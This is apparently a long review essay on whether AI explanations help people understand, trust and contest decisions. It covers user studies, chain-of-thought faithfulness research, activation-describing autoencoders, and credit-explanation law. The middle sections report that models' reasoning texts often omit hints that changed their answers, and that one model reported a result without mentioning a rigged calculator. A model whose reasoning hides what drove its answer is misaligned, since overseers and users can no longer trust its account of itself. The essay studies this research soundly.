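When people rate their understanding lower after a test, it shows that their rating depends on when researchers ask for it. In most studies, researchers ask right after the explanation, before people have had a chance to discover what they don't know. The drop doesn't prove that the first rating was too high, though, because hard questions can lower anyone's confidence.

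Training in machine learning doesn't remove the problem. Chromik and colleagues cite a study in which even data scientists and machine-learning engineers took explanatory charts at face value and failed to use them to find faults. Novices may still be worse off. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, cites one study in which novices benefited less from explanations than experts did and were more likely to be satisfied without good reason.

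Plain-language explanations may not help people recognize an AI system's limits. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested this with a system that answers questions about pictures. People struggled to work out what the system could do, even in a deliberately simple case.

### Explanations with nothing in them

Social psychologists have found that people are more likely to grant a request that comes with a reason, even if the reason conveys no information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and Krémer, 2019) tested whether this also holds for software. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food. One group got no explanations, another got real ones, and a third got "placebic" explanations, which looked like reasons but gave no information. The placebic explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones, but with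 only 30 people in three groups, the study could easily have missed a difference.

Plausible but unfaithful explanations don't always make people more likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest had been winners or losers, and gave some of them AI predictions with such explanations. These participants were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation. Participants mostly relied on their own intuition, which is easier when judging a pop song than a nutrition plan.

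In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had participants watch a program classify images, so they could see how often it was right. Participants still significantly underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. Their judgement depended partly on whether the program seemed to reason as they would, which is a poor guide if an accurate model uses unfamiliar patterns.

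### Talking to the explanation

Non-experts often say they would rather ask questions than read a fixed chart. Paterakis and colleagues describe a study in which non-experts wanted explanations as conversations and also wanted to know whether an explanation was correct. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, gave people conversational explanations and measured how they used them.

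The 306 participants, most of whom had no background in machine learning, each judged ten loan applications. For each one, they saw 11 facts about the applicant, made a decision, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. The researchers chose ten cases on which the AI was right seven times. One group got only the advice. A second could also explore a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including Shapley shares and counterfactuals. A third got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot, and a fourth from a scripted chatbot that steered participants towards the facts they had relied on in their first decision. A fifth could type any question to an assistant built on the language model GPT-4, which ran the explanation methods and put the results into words.

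The researchers scored how often people kept a correct first answer when the AI's advice was wrong, and how often they gave up a wrong one when the advice was right. Both scores ran from 0 to 1.

| Help with the advice | Kept a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer | Final accuracy | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.35 | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.29 | 0.50 | 65% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 0.23 | 0.60 | 67% | 52 |
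| Scripted chat about the user's own reasons | 0.26 | 0.52 | 64% | 45 |
| Language-model chat | 0.11 | 0.48 | 63% | 62 |

All four kinds of explanation made people significantly worse at keeping a correct answer, and people using the language-model chat did worse on this than those using the dashboard. Only the scripted chat made people reliably better at giving up a wrong answer. The explanations drew people towards the AI's answer whether or not it was right. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group would have done better by copying the AI. People who used the language model spent nearly three times as long on the task as those with no explanation, so rushing doesn't explain the overreliance.

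The first column is less precise than it looks, because the AI was wrong on only three loans, so each person's score is based on at most three decisions. He and colleagues also recruited the language-model group after the others, so that comparison is a little less reliable. But the drop from 0.57 to below 0.30 appeared in three groups recruited at the same time as the first group.

People with the dashboard or a scripted chat rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did. According to the paper's abstract, conversation led to better understanding than the dashboard did, but the tests showed no significant difference in how well people felt they understood. On the one objective measure, the language-model group did significantly worse than the other three groups with explanations.

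### Knowing which facts the model used

That objective measure compared the three facts each person had relied on most with the facts that counted most in the AI's prediction. Its correlation with final accuracy was 0.33. Perceived understanding was measured by people's ratings of whether the explanations had helped them understand the influential facts. Its correlation with accuracy was only 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

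Objective and perceived understanding were both linked to overreliance to about the same degree, so the evidence doesn't clearly favor real understanding over the feeling of it. The correlation with keeping a correct answer was −0.30 for the objective measure and −0.29 for the perceived one. The objective measure also shows only that a person used the same facts as the AI, so someone who simply adopted the AI's reasons along with its answers would score well. Because the AI was more accurate than most people working alone, copying it would improve their accuracy too. A better test would ask people to predict the AI's decision on a new applicant.

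He and colleagues suspect that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth. Their results fit that account, but they did not ask participants to explain the AI and then rate their understanding again, as Chromik and colleagues did. The explanations may instead have worked as arguments. Advice that comes with five kinds of supporting evidence is harder to reject than advice alone, even for someone who doesn't overestimate their understanding of the AI. Some people also asked the language model for its own assessment of whether the applicant was creditworthy, using it as a second adviser rather than as a way to inspect the first.

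### Charts that a language model explains

Companies that already produce explanatory charts could have a language model write a caption for each. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*. They showed 128 people charts from seven scenarios, including credit risk, heart attacks, bicycle rental and faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart twice, once alone and once with a caption by GPT-5.6 Sol. The caption described what the AI was for, how to read the chart and what the chart showed in that case.

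After each chart, people rated two statements from 1 to 5. Average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 without the text to 3.96 with it, equivalent to about one rating in three going up by a point. Average trust in the model's prediction rose by 0.26, from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose in all seven scenarios. An earlier run with 63 other people and an older language model gave slightly larger gains, so the effect on ratings seems reliable.

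Truss and colleagues did not measure objective understanding. Nobody had to predict an output, find an error or decide whether to follow the model, so the higher ratings could reflect better understanding or a stronger illusion of it. They acknowledge both possibilities and recommend comprehension checks and measures of reliance for future work. Nearly all of the rise in trust was associated with the rise in perceived understanding, but people who wrongly believed they understood would show the same pattern.

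The texts also went beyond explanation, because the researchers had told the language model to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text for the circuit boards, where perceived understanding rose most, ended with the statement that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That gives readers a reason to trust the system but doesn't help them understand how it works. A third version with an uninformative text of the same length and tone would have shown how much of the gain came from the content.

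The participants with the least experience of explanation tools gained the most on both ratings. They may have had the most to learn, since a chart crowded with coloured dots is hard to read without help, but they are also the least able to tell whether the text describes the chart correctly. In all, 59% of participants said they used explanation tools at least weekly, so most were not complete novices.

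### What the reviews add up to

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 published studies and found a weak average correlation between explainability and trust, about 0.20, which accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. Results differed between studies far more than chance would produce, so the average may describe few real systems. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and even a strong correlation would not show that people trusted the right systems.

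Decision performance is a more relevant measure. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes a meta-analysis of 44 studies from nine papers, in which people performed better overall with help from explainable AI. The benefit was greater with text than with tables, perhaps because a reader can quickly judge a highlighted phrase. But an AI's advice can improve decisions without any explanation, so a fair test compares people who get explanations with people who get the same advice without them. Paterakis and colleagues report that, in the studies they reviewed, individual explanations did not significantly improve performance over showing how confident the AI was. Explanations that used rules or examples often increased reliance even on wrong predictions.

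Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, found a similar gap between agreement and accuracy. They had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a model that first identified features of the game, such as the total of the player's hand, and then suggested a move. Some players could see what the model had identified, and some could also correct it. The explanations made people agree with the model more often but did not significantly improve their play. The researchers split the players into eight groups, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

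Most explanation methods have never been tested this way. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts suggesting an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation with people.

The true share of papers that tested with people is probably higher, because the search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", a common name for this kind of research. An earlier survey that Suh and colleagues cite found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had tested with users. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their own figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested with people.

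The quality of the tests is also a problem. Thirteen of the 128 papers omitted the number of participants. Many simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. Asking whether a method is explainable measures perceived understanding, so much of this small body of evidence relies on a feeling that Chromik and colleagues found to be fragile.

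### Explanations that make checking cheap

The strongest case for explanations rests on the idea that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain. If checking is hard and a mistake would matter little, it is sensible to accept the advice. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), based on experiments in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. When the AI only names an exit, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer, but when it also draws the route, they only need to see whether the line crosses a wall. The researchers found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking easier in this way.

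This would explain much of the conflicting evidence. A Shapley chart shows a lender that credit history counted heavily, but the lender still can't quickly check whether the applicant will repay. Participants in the study by He and colleagues also earned only five pence for each correct decision, on top of a fixed payment, so they had little reason to question the AI's advice.

Factory inspection is closer to the maze. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), researchers at ETH Zurich gave domain experts either an AI's verdict alone or the verdict with a heatmap showing which part of the image had led to it. In the manufacturing task, the median error rate with the heatmap was a fifth of the rate without it. An inspector can look at the highlighted part of a product image and judge whether anything is wrong. But these were experts doing real work, and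 a lay person might not recognise a fault even when the heatmap highlighted it.

An explanation can also improve people's decisions even if they find it less understandable than other kinds of help. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people judge eight loan requests with different kinds of help. Counterfactual explanations improved overall accuracy, although people rated them as less understandable. When the AI was right, they also made people more willing to follow it and reduced mental effort. Feature-based explanations did not improve accuracy over the other kinds of help. Choosing explanations by how well users said they understood them would therefore have excluded the most helpful ones.

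### Making people think first

Designers can also use cognitive forcing, which means procedures that require people to think before accepting advice, such as asking for their own answer first or withholding the explanation until they request it. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several of these designs on a task in which people changed a meal's ingredients to reduce its carbohydrates, and found less overreliance than with ordinary explanations. Cau and Spano note that people in that study who enjoy mental effort performed better than those who don't, so the designs may help least the people who are least inclined to check. Even the better performers trusted and liked these designs less than simple explanations.

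Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the measures that had a positive effect. They list explanations based on features or examples, and displays of the AI's uncertainty, as having no effect. Nearly all of the experiments used novices, and about a third used a simulated AI, so it is unclear how well the measures would work for people who use a real system every day.

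Asking people to answer before they see the advice isn't enough by itself. Everyone in the study by He and colleagues did this, and the people with explanations still abandoned correct answers. The chatbot that directed people back to their own reasons did not help either. Having to think again after the advice arrives may matter, since people can then compare it with their first answer.

### A measure that would settle it

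To find out whether perceived understanding is a good guide, researchers need to compare it with people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. One simple score uses only the cases in which a person's first answer differs from the AI's:

discrimination = share of correct advice adopted − share of wrong advice adopted

Someone who switches to the AI's answer 90% of the time both when it is right and when it is wrong scores zero, however accurate the AI is. Someone who switches 80% of the time when it is right and 20% when it is wrong scores 60 percentage points. People who report more understanding should score higher if perceived understanding is worth asking about. If explanations mainly persuade, these people will follow more of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong, and score no better.

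Each person would need to receive wrong advice often enough for their score to be reliable. With 60 decisions and an AI that is right 70% of the time, each person would get wrong advice 18 times. Someone who is right 60% of the time alone would start with the correct answer in about 11 of those cases, compared with about two in the loan experiment. One group should get the advice without reasons and another should get it with an empty explanation, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of getting any explanation.

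Retesting people without the AI would also be worthwhile. Truss and colleagues cite research in which people received correct advice with wrong explanations. Their decisions with the AI would have looked fine, but the explanations taught them faulty ways of reasoning, which they kept using after the AI was gone.

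## Can a language model's written reasoning serve as its explanation?

In the caption experiment by Truss and colleagues, a language model explained another system's output. Chatbots can also give an account of their own answers in sentences, so readers don't have to learn to interpret a chart.

If a user asks a language model "why?" after it answers, the model writes a post-hoc explanation, which cannot have affected that answer. Many recent models also write reasoning text, which is step-by-step text that comes before the answer. Reasoning text can change the answer because a language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far. Once the model has written "16 divided by 4 is 4", for example, that sentence is part of the input for everything that follows. Developers train models to write reasoning text because it makes them more accurate on hard problems.

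That gives reasoning text a better claim to be an explanation, but it doesn't guarantee a complete or accurate one. The network does many calculations for every token, and most of them never appear in words. Whether the text is faithful is also a separate question from whether lay people read it correctly, since they could perfectly understand a text that omits the deciding factor.

### What users get to see

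Most people who use the leading companies' models never see the raw reasoning text. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, says that developers can get either a summary or no reasoning text, and that newer models return none by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, with a summary only on request. Google calls the summaries for its Gemini models "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". People who want the full text need a model with published weights, such as DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies that host gpt-oss to return the full text by default, although it does not do this for the models it hosts itself.

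A summary lacks the main advantage of reasoning text. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that produces the answer never receives it. The summary is therefore a post-hoc explanation of the reasoning text and may omit parts of it. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for the capital of France. The answer is one sentence. The summary runs to more than 70 words and includes the idea of adding a hint of the city's charm, but it doesn't explain how the network came up with "Paris".

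### Leaving out what changed the answer

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They give the model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with an added line, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

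Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer 10,276 times. According to an AI judge, the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models were not clearly better. The type of hint mattered a great deal:

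| Hint | Reasoning texts that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| A label attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |

The higher figures don't show that models have improved since 2025. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure, and suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed. The figures also depend on the counting method. A second method, which started with a keyword search, put acknowledgement of the professor's opinion at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. A text that mentions the professor but then argues for B on other grounds would pass a keyword search, even though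 its readers would still think the professor's opinion had made no difference.

In a keyword search, about 87.5% of reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but answers are also much shorter than reasoning texts and leave out most of what is in them. In either case, a user who sees only the answer will rarely learn about the hint.

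Reasoning text can be unfaithful even without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which a model answered "yes" both when asked if X was greater than Y and when asked if Y was greater than X. Its own tests also found reasoning texts that omitted important parts of a decision. A correct answer does not guarantee a faithful reasoning text, since *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between the two.

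### Eighty people and fifty questions

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, studied how people read reasoning text. They wanted to know whether readers can tell which sentences affect later ones. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solved 15 school maths problems, and the researchers split the resulting texts into sentences. They then deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write the next part again. An earlier sentence c counts as a cause of a later sentence t if

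M(question, sentences 1 to t − 1) ≠ M(question, sentences 1 to t − 1 without c)

Here M is the next sentence the model writes, and ≠ means that the two versions differ in meaning. Another language model judged whether they differed, and the researchers kept only clear cases. They set the models to always choose the most probable continuation, so random variation could not explain a change.

The 80 participants were native English speakers with university degrees. Each answered 50 questions, with a bonus for high scores. Each question showed the reasoning text up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Deleting exactly one of the four changed the target, and participants also saw how the text would continue without that sentence.

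One problem is about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and asks for his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the four options are:

- A, which notes that James is doing sprints
- B, which restates the problem, including the 60 metres
- C, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step"
- D, which proposes to begin with the components.

C is the correct answer, because when the researchers deleted it, the model continued with "So first, maybe I should find" instead of the target. B seems the obvious choice because it contains the 60 metres, but the model wrote the target without B too, presumably because the question also gave the distance.

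Participants averaged 29% correct, where guessing would give 25%, and nobody reached 50%. Those with a background in science or experience of AI did no better, and neither did those who took longer. Pooling their judgements helped only a little. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right 40% of the time.

Participants scored much higher on DeepSeek-R1's texts (37.8%) than on Qwen-3's (20.9%, which is worse than guessing). The choice of questions may account for some of this difference, since there were only about 25 per model. Still, readers' intuitions apparently led them away from the right sentence in Qwen-3's texts.

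### Does deletion capture what readers mean by "because"?

When people say one sentence caused another, they usually mean that the first gives a reason for the second. The deletion test can miss such reasons when the text repeats them. In a problem about sheep, the target sentence gives the number in Charleston as 4 times 20. Most participants chose the sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which is a reason for multiplying by 4. This answer was wrong according to the test, probably because a later sentence repeats the same fact, so the model could do without the first one. The correct answer under the test was "Seattle has 20 sheep", but the text had given that number earlier as well, so repetition can't explain every result.

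The test can also pick out sentences that give no reason. In a problem about the price of glasses, the target is "Wait, is that right?" and the correct choice is the opening phrase, "Okay, let's see." Without that phrase, the model stated the total without stopping to check. The phrase did affect the model's behavior, but a reader could not have found that reason in the text. The effect may also be small. Because the model always wrote its most probable continuation, a drop in the probability of checking from 51% to 49% would count as much as a drop from 99% to 1%.

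Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a measure that avoids this problem. They have a model finish its reasoning 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, then compare how often it reaches the same final answer:

importance of a step = share reaching that answer with the step − share reaching it without the step

In one geometry problem, two steps suggest that there may be a mistake. One made no difference, but the other led to the discovery of a wrong sign in a point's coordinates and raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

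"Let me break this down step by step" would probably matter little by this measure. The models solved all of the problems that Levy and colleagues used, so James's total would probably have been 540 metres either way. Du and colleagues also found fewer important steps in easy problems from the same collection than in hard competition problems.

However, their measure doesn't show that readers were right. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text. More capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best possible score. Even special training helped little when the final answer was correct. The wording of a step therefore reveals only part of its importance, though nobody has tested people on this measure.

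Levy and colleagues can fairly reply that they asked participants to choose the sentence whose absence would change the target, not to say what "because" means. Participants couldn't identify that sentence, which is good evidence that people cannot predict how a model uses its own text from one sentence to the next. It doesn't show that they misunderstood the calculation or would have missed an error in it.

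### The text people prefer to read

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed 100 people five questions about events that overlapped in time, along with the answers. Each person also saw one of four kinds of text, with 25 people per kind: DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation written after the answer, or a short derivation that a program had put together from the relevant facts.

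| Text | Interpretability | Mental demand | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning text | 3.4 | 4.65 | 4.58 |
| Summary | 4.5 | 2.87 | 2.04 |
| Explanation after the answer | 4.3 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
| Program's derivation | 4.8 | 2.31 | 2.42 |

The interpretability scores measure only perceived understanding. They average people's agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion". People gave their lowest ratings to the only text that could have influenced DeepSeek-R1's answer, and their highest to a text that no language model had written.

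The researchers also trained four smaller models on each kind of text. Three of them were most accurate when trained on the full reasoning text, which suggests that the most useful training text isn't the easiest for people to read. Bhambri and colleagues recommend writing separate explanations for users. These would be more readable but would lose the link between the text and the answer.

### Reading it to judge an answer

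A lay user may care more about whether a chatbot's answer is right than about how the chatbot reached it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates eight problems each from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants, 25 in each of five groups, earned more for judging the answers correctly. The last column below is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

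| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 65% | 52% |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text persuades people without informing them, and that only the arguments for and against improved their judgement. Their figures are more favourable to reasoning text. People who read it accepted 15 percentage points more of the correct answers and only 2 points more of the wrong ones. Overall, they judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same as the group that saw the arguments for and against. However, they were no better at catching wrong answers than people who saw no reasoning. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers,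 so even the drop from 53% to 47% could be due to chance.

### Putting a network's activity into words

Since reasoning text can omit what mattered, researchers have also tried to translate a network's internal activity into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from Anthropic that, unlike the probes behind the TalkTuner dashboard, needs no list of properties to look for. It uses two modified copies of the language model. The first receives the activity numbers for one token, h, and writes a description. The second sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training makes this error as small as possible:

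error = ‖h − numbers recovered from the description‖²

The recovered numbers capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activity at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back to numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. The rhyme changed to match about half the time.

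Another example shows how the tool might fill a gap in a model's own account. The researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the calculator's different result. The tool's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and a separate method supported this.

The descriptions also contain many false claims, including invented names and quotations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for broad themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several tokens. The researchers can check claims about the original text, but not most claims about what the network was doing with it.

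Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that recovering the numbers shows only that a description contains enough information to identify them. A shelf mark identifies a library book without summarising it. They accept that experiments like the one with the mouse show a causal connection, but not that the description explains it correctly. They also worry about what the public will believe. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language announcement with a public demonstration, presents the method as training Claude to explain its own activity. Some news reports then described it as revealing what models really think.

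In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether such descriptions reveal a hint's influence. They gave the small model Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge used the description to decide whether the square had misled it or it would have been wrong anyway. Early in training, the descriptions became more useful for making this judgement, but they then stopped improving, and changes to the method did not help. The network's activity may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the square.

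The researchers did make the descriptions more accurate about the original text. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that ordinary training makes descriptions better for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds unsupported details. Chen proposes a training method that limits these details. For now, a lay reader who doubted a chatbot's reasoning text would gain little from checking it against these descriptions, because they need checking too.

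### Readers who can check the steps

An unfaithful reasoning text can still contain a good argument. Anyone who knows percentages can confirm that 25% of 16 is 4, whether or not that step produced the model's answer. Being able to check the argument mainly helps people who know something about the subject. In the exam study, Palod and colleagues found that reasoning texts and summaries helped most when people were familiar with a problem. When people weren't confident that they could solve it, the arguments for and against helped most.

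Developers and auditors can also search thousands of reasoning texts for signs of misconduct, and some signs can turn up even when the texts are incomplete. In Young's tests, models mentioned hints most often in their reasoning texts when the hints involved breaking rules. The search may also work better on harder tasks, because a model is more likely to need its written steps. Du and colleagues found at least one important step in almost every text about the hardest competition problems. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of reasoning text to task difficulty, and describes reasoning models as more faithful than other language models but far from perfect.

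When someone has only one reasoning text about one decision, what the text mentions is better evidence than what it leaves out. If a language model had ranked April, the rejected job applicant, and its reasoning text had given her sex as a reason to rank her lower, she would have good grounds to suspect discrimination. If the text had not mentioned her sex, she still couldn't conclude that her sex had made no difference.

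## Can people use the explanations they are given to contest or change a decision?

A reason for a low ranking is useful to April only if she is told it. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, so lending is the oldest test of what people can do with an explanation the law entitles them to.

### How a score becomes a list of reasons

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give its main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

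Lenders usually choose the reasons from a list of short standard phrases, called reason codes. Suppose Tom's bank used a simple points system with a pass mark of 160, and Tom scored 140.

| Factor | Tom | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 60 | 55 | 70 |
| Debt | 20 | 45 | 48 |
| Age of oldest account | 25 | 30 | 58 |
| Recent credit applications | 35 | 32 | 34 |
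| Total | 140 | 162 | 210 |

The CFPB accepts two ways of picking the reasons, along with any method that gives much the same results. The bank can compare Tom with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. The first reason is then debt, where he scored 25 points below their average, and the second is the age of his oldest account, where he scored 5 points below. Or the bank can compare him with all applicants, which puts account age first, at 33 points below average, and debt second, at 28. Both lists are accurate and lawful, but the first is more useful to Tom because he can pay off debt, and 25 more points would get him the loan, while he can only wait for his account to get older.

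The bank doesn't have to explain to Tom how or why a factor counted against him. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". So he might read "debt" without learning how far he fell short or how much he would have to repay. The bank must also name a factor, such as the age of a car, even if its connection with repaying a loan is unclear to the applicant. That reason is true but given without a justification, like the word "our" in Burrell's spam filter.

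A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, gives people more help with correcting errors. If the bank relied on a credit report, it has to name the company that supplied the report, and Tom can then get a copy and dispute any mistakes. If the bank used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four factors that lowered it. Those factors don't count as the reasons for the refusal, which the bank has to state separately.

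Both of the CFPB's methods assume that each factor has its own points. A neural network doesn't score factors separately, so a bank that uses one needs a post-hoc method such as Shapley values, which also depend on the choice of baseline.

### American rules in late 2026

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied the duty to complex algorithms and told lenders they had to give specific reasons even when their technology made this difficult. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) told them not to rely on the checklist in the agency's sample forms if the listed reasons did not match the real ones. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. It also withdrew a circular on algorithmic scores in hiring that day, which might have helped April if her employer had bought its rankings from an outside company.

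Lenders must still give reasons that accurately describe the factors they scored, so a bank can't lawfully choose whichever phrase is convenient. But lenders no longer have current guidance from the agency on applying that rule to AI.

Even an accurate reason for refusing credit may not reveal discrimination. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. An applicant whose refusal letter gives "employment record" as the reason can't tell from those words whether this has happened.

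Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). With the full list of data, Tom could spot a debt he had already repaid, which a four-item list of reasons might not mention. He would still need the reasons to know which entries mattered.

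### A refusal over ten euros a month

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a contract costing €10 a month to a woman identified in court papers as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her unable to afford it. When she asked how the firm had reached this result, it said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it showed her indicated very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

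The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the firm had not given CK this information. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling then decided that the firm had done enough, although the firm had told her nothing more. She went back to court, where an expert advised that she should get the formula, her value for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

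The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It reasoned that the right is meant to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

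A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges also did not accept complexity as an excuse for companies. An explanation has to show the person which of their data the system used. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

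Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The judges held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person can see. An Austrian rule that normally denied access when it would expose a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The review the judges required resembles the confidential audit that reformers have proposed as a remedy for secrecy, except that it starts with one person's complaint.

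The ruling gives people a stronger right than the American rules do, since the word "debt" alone would hardly explain how a system used someone's data. But it came more than five years after CK won her first case, and it left the Vienna court to decide what she should receive. Few people would go to that trouble over a phone contract, which supports Edwards and Veale's worry about putting the burden on individuals.

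A correct explanation may also leave CK with little to contest. The expert listed her date of birth, address and sex among the data that might have gone into the score. She could have the firm correct a wrong address. But if the address was right and people in her area often missed payments, she would need evidence about other people to argue that the rule was unfair.

The duty also leaves some people out because it covers only fully automated decisions. In 2023 the CJEU ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But a manager who used April's ranking as one consideration among several could probably avoid the duty.

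### A right with an uncertain starting date

The EU's AI Act partly fills that gap, because its right to an explanation also covers decisions in which a person uses an AI system's output. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask the organisation that used the system what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It covers most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope notes, judging people's creditworthiness.

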